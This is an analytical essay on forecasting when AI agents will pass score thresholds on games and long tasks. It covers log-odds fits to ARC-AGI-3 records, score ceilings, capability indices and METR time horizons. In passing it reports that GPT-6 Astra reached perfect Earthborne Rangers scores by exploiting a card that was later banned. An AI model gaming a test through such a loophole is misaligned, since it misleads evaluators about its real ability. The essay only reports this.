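Performance on a single task often plateaus for a long time and then improves abruptly. ByteDance notes that the law can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks, and many long games have them, such as a boss that the player must defeat to continue. We therefore can't use the curve to predict when an agent will finish a particular game.

A rising best score could also come from luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. To check this, ByteDance ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, both for 12 continuous hours and in six separate two-hour attempts. It averaged 43.0 in the continuous run and 36.1 when taking the best of the six attempts. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent was building on its earlier work.

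That seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding, also from July, that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve at Earthborne Rangers, but the two tests are very different. In *EdgeBench*, an agent can keep a working program, change one part and learn whether the score went up, without losing anything if the change fails. In Earthborne Rangers, it has to start again each time, with only its notes to help it play better. A model that is good at improving a piece of work can evidently still be poor at improving its own play.

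### The claim that learning speed doubles every three months

ByteDance also compared models released from September 2025 onwards. It chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 out of 100, and defined learning speed as the points gained over the next two hours. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Based on a line through the best two models at each date, learning speed doubled about every three months.

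These two figures are not quite consistent. An eightfold rise over the 221 days between the models means a doubling every 74 days, but doubling every three months would give only about a 5.4-fold rise. With so few models, the estimate depends heavily on which ones are at the ends of the line.

Matching the first attempts removes some of the effect of prior knowledge, but probably not all of it. A newer model may already know a technique that it doesn't need until an hour into the task, and using it would count as learning. The models also ran in different harnesses, Codex for OpenAI's and Claude Code for the others. The doubling can't go on for long, because an agent that starts at 7 out of 100 can gain at most 93 points.

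Only eight of the full set's 134 tasks are games. On those eight, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about 39 after 12 hours, well below Opus 4.8's average of 51. ByteDance also left out tasks whose main difficulty is visual, so we can infer little from the trend about games that an agent plays from images of the screen.

Putting months into the formula for S(t) would also be a mistake, because the formula describes hours within a run by one model, while the three-month doubling compares different models. Neither implies that the success rate on a game will follow the same curve over calendar time. The doubling does suggest that newer models achieve more within a fixed time limit, which matters for any long game that limits an agent's hours.

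### Training on similar games

Developers can also train a model on games like those in the test. Anthropic hasn't explained why Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8. ARC Prize credits strong logical reasoning, which doesn't explain how the model acquired that skill. The Decoder considers targeted training plausible. People could have labelled useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploring, finding rules and correcting mistakes.

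The main evidence for this is that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. If its reasoning had simply become much better, we would expect a large gain on both. But the two tests may reward better play differently. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that halves its actions on a level can quadruple its score for that level, so the same improvement could produce a much smaller gain under another scoring rule.

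The comparison within Witness avoids that problem, but it covers only two games. Opus 5 played well in the one with familiar mechanics and poorly in the one with an unusual combination of rules.

A stronger test would vary the format and the rules separately. Testers could write new games in the ARC-AGI-3 format with unusual rules, and put familiar rules into a format that no developer has seen. If a new model gains mainly on games in the familiar format, it has probably learned the format. If it gains mainly on games with familiar rules, training on similar puzzles is the more likely cause. Similar gains on all games, including those with both a new format and new rules, would suggest better general reasoning.

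Astra's results on Earthborne Rangers are some evidence of a broader improvement. In July, Epoch AI took models' poor scores on this obscure game as a sign that they "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of material they trained on. Astra and later leading models have since done better on average than the median person. Probably few developers targeted this game, but they may well have trained on other card and board games, and nobody outside the companies can check.

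Targeted training and general ability may also be hard to separate over time. Ning compares ARC-AGI-3 with early coding tests. Models first mastered small benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, then regularly updated competitions, and now work as coding agents. He thinks that as developers train on more unusual cases, progress on interactive games could follow the same path. A gain specific to one test in 2026 could then become the start of a broader one, and how soon other games benefit would depend on what developers train on next.

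## Fitting a curve to scores and reading off a crossing date

Forecasters usually don't know what developers will train on next, but they can still extend the trend in published scores. On ARC-AGI-3, the predicted date of reaching 50 percent depends heavily on how they do this. A straight line through the best scores available in early June 2026 reached 50 percent in 2035. A line through the log-odds of the scores available by late July reached 50 percent in mid-August. The first score above 50 percent came on 3 September.

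### The procedure

1. Choose one test, with a fixed set of tasks, harness and pass condition.
2. List the scores by date and keep only the records, meaning scores higher than all earlier ones.
3. Convert each record p to log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a straight line L = a + bt, where t is the time in days.
5. Solve for L = 0, which gives t = −a/b as the crossing date.
6. Work out how far the date could move, given the scatter of the records and the choices made along the way.

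A rise from 0.5% to 1% is about the same size in log-odds as a rise from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. The second rise is much larger only when measured in percentage points.

The ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a success rate, so converting it to odds doesn't give the odds of any event. The conversion still keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent, but the scoring rule gives no reason to expect the converted scores to follow a straight line.

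### Testing the method on ARC-AGI-3

The record on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 percent on 25 March to 7.8 percent on 9 July. In log-odds, that is a rise from −5.29 to −2.47, or 2.82 in 106 days. At the same pace, the record would reach zero log-odds, or 50 percent, in another 93 days, on about 10 October.

The table repeats this calculation for three dates on which a new record came out. Each forecast uses only the first record and the latest one.

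| Forecast made | Latest record | Line in percentage points | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 June | 1.5 percent | June 2035 | mid-February 2027 |
| 9 July | 7.8 percent | March 2028 | 10 October 2026 |
| 24 July | 30.16 percent | 13 October 2026 | 16 August 2026 |

Log-odds gave the better forecast each time. The June forecast was still more than five months late, the first July forecast was five weeks late, and the second was 18 days early. These fits only illustrate the method, because a line fits any two points exactly and leaves no residuals for estimating its error.

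Other reasonable choices give different dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which set the first record, on 5 February, seven weeks before ARC-AGI-3 came out. The two July models got their scores on the day they were released, so it is more consistent to date the first record by its model's release too. This moves the 9 July forecast from 10 October to 21 November, and the 24 July forecast from 16 August to 25 August.

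The prompt also changed after the first record, so a forecaster who applied the first step strictly would start with the 1.5 percent from about 1 June. A straight line in log-odds from that score to the 7.8 percent on 9 July reaches 50 percent on about 2 September, a day before the actual crossing. The close match is mostly luck, because a June score of 1 percent would have given 22 August and a score of 2 percent would have given 13 September. With this many defensible fits, one is likely to be close to the right date.

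The choice of log-odds is partly arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A small step in a benchmark score can reflect a large step in capability, or the reverse. Statisticians often use another S-shaped curve, the probit, which comes from the normal distribution. As of 9 July, a line fitted on the probit scale reached 50 percent on about 16 November, five weeks later than the line fitted in log-odds. By 24 July the two dates were about a week apart, because the curves differ most in the tails and the record had moved out of the tail.

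### Putting a range on the date

By 24 July there were four records, including the 1.5 percent from June. A least-squares line, which minimises the sum of the squared distances to all four in log-odds, reaches zero (a 50 percent success rate) on about 9 September. The standard formula for a fitted line gives an 80 percent range from 2 August to 25 December. The 95 percent range has no latest date, because four records this scattered can't rule out a flat line at that confidence level.

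The range extends much further after the central date than before it, because the remaining time doubles if the true pace is half the estimate but only halves if the true pace is twice the estimate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry by bootstrapping, which meant refitting their curves to 10,000 random samples from their data. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, their central date for matching human experts was December 2026, with a 95 percent range from August 2025 to May 2033.

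Even a range like this is probably too narrow, because the formula treats each record as a line plus independent noise of constant size. Real records can only go up, and they jump when testers change the rules or a model finds a trick.

### When scores near zero set the slope

The lowest scores have the most influence on a line in log-odds, and they are also the least reliable. The 9 July forecast would have put the crossing on 21 September if the March record had been 0.25 percent, and seven weeks later, on 9 November, if it had been 1 percent.

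ARC Prize's recalculation in April had this kind of effect. It raised the best score from 0.37 to 0.50 percent, which moved the 9 July forecast nine days later.

A score of zero has no log-odds, since ln(0) is undefined. A common fix is to add half a win and half a loss to the results. An agent that wins none of its 40 runs then gets log-odds of −4.4, and one that wins none of 100 gets −5.3. The starting point of the line therefore depends on the number of runs, even if the agent never won a game.

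A safer approach is to leave out scores below about 2 percent, or to give them less weight. On ARC-AGI-3, leaving them out would have made it impossible to draw a line until 24 July. A line through the two remaining records, from 9 and 24 July, crosses on 1 August, a month too early. Two records only 15 days apart reflect the order in which two companies released their models more than the pace of progress.

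### Waiting for the next model

A fitted line rises every day, but the record changes only when someone tests a new model or a new set-up. Up to 24 July, the gaps between records were 68, 38 and 15 days, or about 40 on average. If the line crosses at a random point in a 40-day gap, the next record is on average 20 days away. Adding 20 days to the forecast of 16 August gives 5 September. This is close to the true date partly by luck, as before, but the adjustment is sound, and forecasts without it will tend to be early.

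The record also depends on which settings the tester runs. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in its Standard harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and Astra scored above 50 percent only at the top three. It scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 35.2 percent with reasoning effort set to none. If ARC Prize had tested only medium effort, the record on 3 September would have been 38.6 percent. This could plausibly have happened, since ARC Prize had tested Claude Opus 5 at just one setting six weeks earlier.

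Someone forecasting a published result should therefore ask when the next strong model is likely to come out, who will test it, and how thoroughly. A delay of one release can matter more than any refinement of the curve.

### How an assumed ceiling changes the date

Using ordinary log-odds means assuming that scores can reach 100 percent. If some games are unwinnable or some tasks are faulty, the score will level off at a lower ceiling c. The forecaster then replaces ln(p/(1 − p)) with ln(p/(c − p)), and the crossing comes when the new expression reaches ln(0.5/(c − 0.5)) instead of zero.

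Applied to the ARC-AGI-3 records of 25 March and 9 July, different ceilings give these dates:

| Assumed ceiling | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10 October 2026 |
| 80 percent | 19 October 2026 |
| 60 percent | 15 November 2026 |
| 55 percent | 6 December 2026 |
| 50 percent or lower | never |

A ceiling of 80 percent delays the crossing by only nine days, because the curve is still steep when it passes 50 percent. The ceiling has a large effect on the date only when it is close to that threshold. A forecaster who thinks the ceiling is about 90 percent can mostly ignore it. If the ceiling could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent, the forecaster needs to assign a substantial probability to the crossing never happening.

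The early scores can't determine the ceiling, since every curve in the table passes exactly through both records. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from other sources, such as the results of expert players, a check for faulty tasks, or agents in stronger harnesses. For ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness later showed that the games themselves impose almost no ceiling. An agent limited to the Standard harness could still have a lower ceiling if some games require it to remember more than it can put in its notes.

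Pimpale and colleagues also had to assume ceilings, and used 100 percent for most benchmarks. RE-Bench scores can exceed the expert's score of 1, so they set its ceiling at 1.67, the average of the best scores that the test's designers thought possible. An error in that ceiling would have little effect on the predicted date of reaching 1 but a large effect on the predicted date of reaching 1.6.

### Tricks and changes of rules

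A forecast from a fitted line is reliable only if the past trend continues, so it can't account for a single discovery that changes how agents play. The clearest case is Earthborne Rangers, where earlier models' scores could not have been used to predict the "massive spike" that Epoch AI saw when Astra exploited the now-banned card.

Epoch AI also changed its scoring, its compaction settings and the game itself within three months, so there is barely an unbroken series of scores. Models it didn't retest in July kept their scores on the old basis, and the August change to compaction raised four models' scores though the models hadn't changed. Some of the rise in a line fitted to these scores would therefore come from changes to the test rather than from better models.

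Log-odds can express the size of such a break in days. OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, a gain of 1.40 in log-odds. At the official series' pace from March to early July, that gain would take about 52 days. The conversion is rough because the official series uses different games, but it shows why a question that accepts any harness can resolve weeks or months before one that specifies the harness.

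The forecaster can start a new series after a known break. For unknown breaks, the best precaution is to widen the range on both sides, because a new trick or a more helpful harness makes the crossing earlier, and a ban or a stricter pass condition makes it later.

### Predicting a score from a general index

Many games have too few scores to fit a curve directly. A forecaster can instead predict how capable models will be in general, and then predict the game score from that. This lets the forecaster use results from many tests to estimate the pace of progress.

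Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of the two approaches. The direct versions predict a benchmark score from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The indirect versions first fit a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from date or computing power, then fit an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that measure. One measure was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers and models gain or lose rating points as chess players do. The other was the first principal component of several benchmarks, the weighted combination of their scores that captures the most variation between models.

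They tested all six on 38 models and six question-answering benchmarks. Each time, they fitted the curves to the earlier models and predicted the best scores among later ones. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
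| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The most accurate method used the release date to predict a general measure of capability, then used that measure to predict benchmark scores. But some of the forecast periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast a year ahead would be. The benchmarks also didn't involve agents.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three agent benchmarks, using the Chatbot Arena rating because it was available for nearly every leading model. They ran models in one simple harness for the "low-elicitation" forecasts and added the best public leaderboard results for the "high-elicitation" ones.

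| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple harness | Forecast for January 2026, best harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54 percent | 87 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55 percent | 66 percent |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73, where 1 is the expert's score | — |

SWE-bench Verified offers a rough check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the highest scores of that year. The forecast of 87 percent was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. It was still useful eleven months ahead, though it came close partly because the best public harness had already reached 62.2 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecast of 54 percent looks much too low, but a fair test would need a run in the researchers' own simple harness, which stopped an agent after 50 messages.

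The researchers warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they fitted the curves mostly to models from before the spread of step-by-step reasoning. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. An indirect forecast fitted to the slower trend would have given dates that were too late for every benchmark, whereas separate direct fits might have captured the faster pace on some of them.

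### The index and ARC-AGI-3

The indirect route can be tried on ARC-AGI-3 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.6 has an index of 155.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1. Between the two, the log-odds of the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 2.82, or 0.46 per index point. If that slope holds, a model needs an index of about 166.4 to score 50 percent. The best model on the index by early July was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, with 162.5. If the top index rose from there at 14 points a year, it would reach 166.4 on about 19 September, 16 days after the actual crossing.

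As with the direct fits, the prediction is close partly by luck. Pimpale and colleagues fit the second step to all the models they have, not only the record holders. Doing this with eight models that ARC Prize had tested by 9 July moves the predicted crossing to late November, mainly because GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43 percent despite an index almost four points higher than that of Opus 4.6. The index values also come from a later edition of Epoch AI's table, so a forecaster in July would have had slightly different ones.

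The next record, 30.16 percent by Claude Opus 5, fitted the line through Opus 4.6 and Sol poorly. Opus 5 has an index of 161.6, only half a point above Sol's, so the line predicts a score of about 10 percent. Part of the gap could be error in the index, since the 90 percent intervals for Opus 5 and Sol each span almost six points. But even a two-point error in the difference between them would raise the prediction only to about 21 percent. Something more specific to the puzzles probably helped Opus 5, such as the training on similar games that some observers suspect.

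Comparing test scores with an index of general ability can show which tests track that ability. For Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI publishes a chart of scores against the index, with a line showing the predicted score. A model above the line plays the game better than its general ability implies. If new models keep landing near the line, a forecaster can reasonably predict the next score from the index. The forecast needs a range as wide as the scatter if the scores vary widely around the line.

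The chart is less suitable for judging how well the index would have predicted past results, because it leaves out Astra's perfect scores with the banned card. Those scores make up the jump that a forecast based on the index was most likely to miss.

The prediction is also somewhat circular. The index draws on 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists Earthborne Rangers and BALROG among them, so a good result on either raises the index used to predict it. One benchmark in 59 has little weight for a model with many results, but it may count for more in the weeks after a release, when few results are available. ARC-AGI-3 isn't on the list, though its two predecessors are.

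An index does not solve the problem of a sudden change in pace either. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which sets out the method of combining benchmarks, acknowledges that its way of detecting accelerations assumes a single turning point, while real accelerations might be more gradual. By the time results from several models confirm a faster trend, a fast-rising game score may already have passed 50 percent.

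### Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty

The published results don't allow a direct fit for the hardest setting of Slay the Spire. GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent, but Ou and Chen published both results on 14 October, so the publication dates give no interval over which to measure a slope. Using model release dates instead wouldn't help much, since a three-point difference could easily be chance. Earlier models won almost no runs, so their log-odds depend mainly on the number of runs.

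A forecast therefore has to use a rate of improvement from another source. To go from 20 percent to 50 percent, an agent needs to gain 1.39 in log-odds. The table shows when that would happen, starting from 14 October 2026.

| Assumed gain in log-odds per month | Crossing on the original game |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (the average on ARC-AGI-3 from March to September) | late November 2026 |
| 0.5 | early January 2027 |
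| 0.2 | mid-May 2027 |
| 0.1 (roughly the pace forecast for SWE-bench Verified in the best harness) | December 2027 |

The ARC-AGI-3 pace seems too fast, because it would have produced a crossing in November and the best published result is still October's 20 percent. This is weak evidence, since a newer model could have improved without anyone publishing a test of it. Another reason to expect slower progress is that players have to judge the long-term value of a card under uncertainty, so one insight into the rules is unlikely to be enough to win, as it can be in an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle.

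A reasonable range for the crossing date is January to December 2027, with a central estimate of May. This assumes that developers keep releasing stronger models, that Epoch AI keeps testing them in the same harness and publishing results about as quickly, and that progress is between 0.1 and 0.5 a month. These limits are a judgement, and the data don't provide a probability for them. As a rough guess, the crossing has about an 80 percent chance of falling within the range.

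The crossing date also depends on the starting win rate, which is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol's 40 runs give an interval of 10 to 35 percent for its true win rate. At a gain of 0.2 a month, a true rate of 10 percent puts the crossing in September 2027, and a rate of 35 percent puts it in January 2027. The true rate is more likely to be below 20 percent than above it, because GPT-6.1 Sol's result was the best among several models.

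A ceiling on the win rate matters less. The specialised engine Amber Eye won 90 of its 100 runs, even though 8e9f also required it to defeat the Heart, an optional final boss. If no player could win more than 90 percent of runs, the crossing would move by only about two weeks at the central pace. Language models also have to click through the game's screens, which could in principle lower their ceiling. But Astra can't be losing many games to misplaced clicks, because it won 98 percent of its runs at the lowest difficulty through the same interface.

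Astra starts higher on the sequel, at 35 percent. The same range of 0.1 to 0.5 a month gives a crossing between late November 2026 and late April 2027, with mid-January as the central estimate. But the game is still changing. AUTOMATON reports that an update added a sixth character, and describes Ascension 10 as the highest difficulty "hitherto" (従来). A forecast question should therefore name the version, the characters and the Ascension level, since a later update could add a harder setting and change what "the highest difficulty" refers to.

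## Forecasting from task length

A forecaster could also predict a crossing date without past scores on the game, even if no agent has played it. The forecaster measures task length by the time a task takes people, tracks the length of task that agents complete in half their attempts, and extends that trend until it passes the length of the game. This could work only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how often agents succeed at it.

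Task length predicts agents' success reasonably well within software, but it didn't help predict their results on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours, but it didn't finish a single game in ARC Prize's official test. People's median attempt at those games lasted 7.4 minutes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

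*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has kept the measure up to date since. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times skilled people took to complete it, or an estimate if nobody did.

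Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) then fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which we can write as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50 percent horizon. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β, so a larger β means a steeper curve. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

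A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knows the project well would often need much less time.

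### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, it reaches a length L after d × log₂(L/h) months. Going from 12 hours to 48 takes two doublings.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is a similar pace.

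Forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time is four or seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A forecaster starting from GPT-5 would have expected a 12-hour horizon in October 2026 with a seven-month doubling time and in April 2026 with a four-month one, both later than Opus 4.6's release.

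But the measurement is too noisy to show that progress was that fast. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The seven-month trend predicted about 5.4 hours for February and the four-month trend about 8.5, so the interval contains both.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model mostly solves and longer ones that it mostly fails. None of METR's tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on its horizon. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, giving its horizon only as at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

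Near the edge of the task set, the result also depends heavily on how METR analyses it. METR's published value for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, and other defensible choices mostly lower it:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the private tasks | falls to 7 h 11 min |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | falls to about 9 hours |
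| Replace the logistic curve with another reasonable one | up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15 percent lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in the human times | perhaps 30 percent lower, with wide uncertainty |

Surprisingly, treating the model as better than it was lowers its horizon, because doing so removes a few failures on very easy tasks. Those failures make the logistic curve shallower, which moves the 50 percent point towards longer tasks.

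The pace of the trend is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. Such an error would matter most when comparing METR's horizons with a game that different people had timed in a different way.

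Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The speed at which models progressed through the 2-to-30-minute range is therefore a poor guide to the speed of later doublings.

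METR has since added much longer tasks. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. In one new task, models designed tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

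### The half-life model

A horizon gives the task length for even odds, but a forecaster often wants the chance of success at some other length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in a 2025 essay on the half-lives of AI agents. Suppose an agent has a constant chance λ of a fatal mistake for each hour that the task would take a person. It gets through a very short stretch dt with probability 1 − λdt, and through t hours with probability e^(−λt). Setting this to one half at the horizon T gives λ = ln 2 / T, and so:

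success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Here errors compound with each hour the task would take a human, as they did earlier with each step. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at a 3-hour task 84 percent of the time and at a 24-hour task 25 percent of the time.

The model makes a prediction that we can check. A success rate of 80 percent requires t/T = log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, so the 80 percent horizon should always be about a third of the 50 percent one. METR's own measurements put it much lower:

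| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon, predicted | 80 percent horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | a little over 1 hour |

The first two rows come from METR's original task set. GPT-5's figures are as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The third row comes from the larger task set that METR adopted in January 2026.

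Part of the gap comes from the choice of fitted curve. METR found that other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80 percent horizon while lowering its 50 percent horizon. In the version with no failures on short tasks, Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 9 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over 2 hours. The ratio is roughly 0.23, which is closer to 0.32 but still below it.

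OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a check independent of METR's curve by estimating how often agents completed OpenAI's own research tasks without help. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate.

| Month | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Tasks of 4 to 8 hours, predicted | Tasks of 4 to 8 hours, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23 percent | 5 percent | 13 percent |
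| October 2026 | 46 percent | 21 percent | 35 percent |

Agents did better on the longer tasks than a model with a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's data, they did worse than predicted on the shorter tasks. Both results mean that success falls more slowly with task length than the model predicts.

### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and each task follows Ord's formula exactly. Across all tasks, the 50 percent horizon is then 3 hours 14 minutes, and the 80 percent horizon is 41 minutes rather than the 63 minutes the formula would give. This happens because the hard tasks lower the average success rate at short lengths and the easy tasks raise it at long lengths.

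In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under the half-life model, its success rate on each of these tasks would be between 40 and 63 percent. At those rates, six attempts per task would give the same result every time on only 3 to 7 percent of the tasks, rather than the observed two thirds.

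When the trend reaches the length of a particular game, an agent may win nearly all its runs of that game or nearly none, so we shouldn't conclude that it will win half. The forecast is closer to a claim that agents will win more often than not at about half of the games that take people this long.

This makes the crossing date for any single game very uncertain, even if the trend continues exactly. In the extreme case, where an agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, METR's curve shows the share of tasks of each length that the agent always completes. At a fixed length, that share rises from 20 to 80 percent over 4/β doublings of the horizon. Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, which gives 6.7 doublings, or 27 months at four months each. With the steeper curve that ignores failures on short tasks, the period is still about 17 months. Games of the same length would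 therefore cross over a span of roughly two years, and the horizon alone can't show when in that span a given game would cross.

### Why a software horizon doesn't carry over to games

The half-life model gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon a 99 percent chance of success on a task that takes people 7.4 minutes, and the shallower logistic curve gives 94 percent. Opus 4.6 finished none of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and neither a better curve nor more accurate human times could have corrected a forecasting error that large.

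Software might be a special case, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, though often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster might be able to use software's doubling time for another domain, but using its horizon as well could put the crossing years too early or too late, since a tenfold difference in horizon is 3.3 doublings.

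The pace of progress on software tasks may not apply to games. A four-month doubling time would have raised the software horizon by a factor of about 2.5 between March and September 2026. Over the same period, models went from finishing no games on ARC-AGI-3 to scoring 62.7 percent.

The absolute values can also differ within one field. *WeirdML Time Horizons* measures horizons on a set of machine-learning problems, using a language model's estimates of how long they take humans. The estimates assume a median AI researcher working without AI, whereas METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks. The same task could count as 5 hours by one standard and 3 hours by the other.

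Naam argues that METR's chart also overstates what agents can do in real software research. The chart gives Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon for real internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Some of the gap arises because a researcher who knows the project finishes faster than the outsiders METR timed. Naam says this was thought to account for a factor of up to ten, but 4 hours is 15 times 16 minutes. Messier tasks probably explain much of the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models, so a horizon depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

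For games, the forecaster also has to choose whether task length means the time to play once or the time to learn to play well. With a 12-hour horizon, the half-life model gives a success rate of 79 to 89 percent for one playthrough of the opening of Earthborne Rangers, which takes 2 to 4 hours. For 30 playthroughs of 3 hours each, it gives about 0.5 percent. Neither length matches METR's measure, because the people METR times are skilled in the field but new to the task. Nobody has timed such players on most of the long games.

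### What happens when researchers lengthen a task

Length might still be a good guide within one domain, even if it is a poor one across domains. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with HORIZON, a set of tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They lengthened the tasks in a controlled way by inserting extra steps or combining several tasks into one. They measured length as the fewest actions that could complete a task, so that an agent's wasted moves wouldn't count.

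The robot arms gave the clearest numbers. The model had to move coloured cubes using four basic commands, and a person judged the result.

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| shortest | 93 percent | 96 percent |
| second | 41 percent | 26 percent |
| third | 26 percent | 11 percent |
| longest | 7 percent | 4 percent |

These rates fall much faster than they would with a constant failure rate. If each level had added one more piece of work as hard as the first, GPT-5-mini's success rate would have fallen from 93 percent to 86, 79 and 74 percent. The samples are small (the rates match 25, 11, 7 and 2 successes in 27 attempts), but 11 in 27 is too far below 86 percent to be bad luck. Combining the pieces evidently created difficulties that the separate pieces didn't have.

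The test may have made the fall steeper because the model had to write a complete plan before the simulator carried it out. An agent that sees the result of each action could notice that a cube had slipped and try again. Both models also date from 2025, and GPT-5-mini is a small one, so these success rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

On websites, agents' success collapsed when tasks became only slightly longer, while on operating systems and databases it held up at greater lengths. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents don't all break down at the same task length. A forecaster therefore needs to measure how success falls with length in the domain in question, and can't assume that it will fall smoothly.

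### How forecasts of the horizon have done

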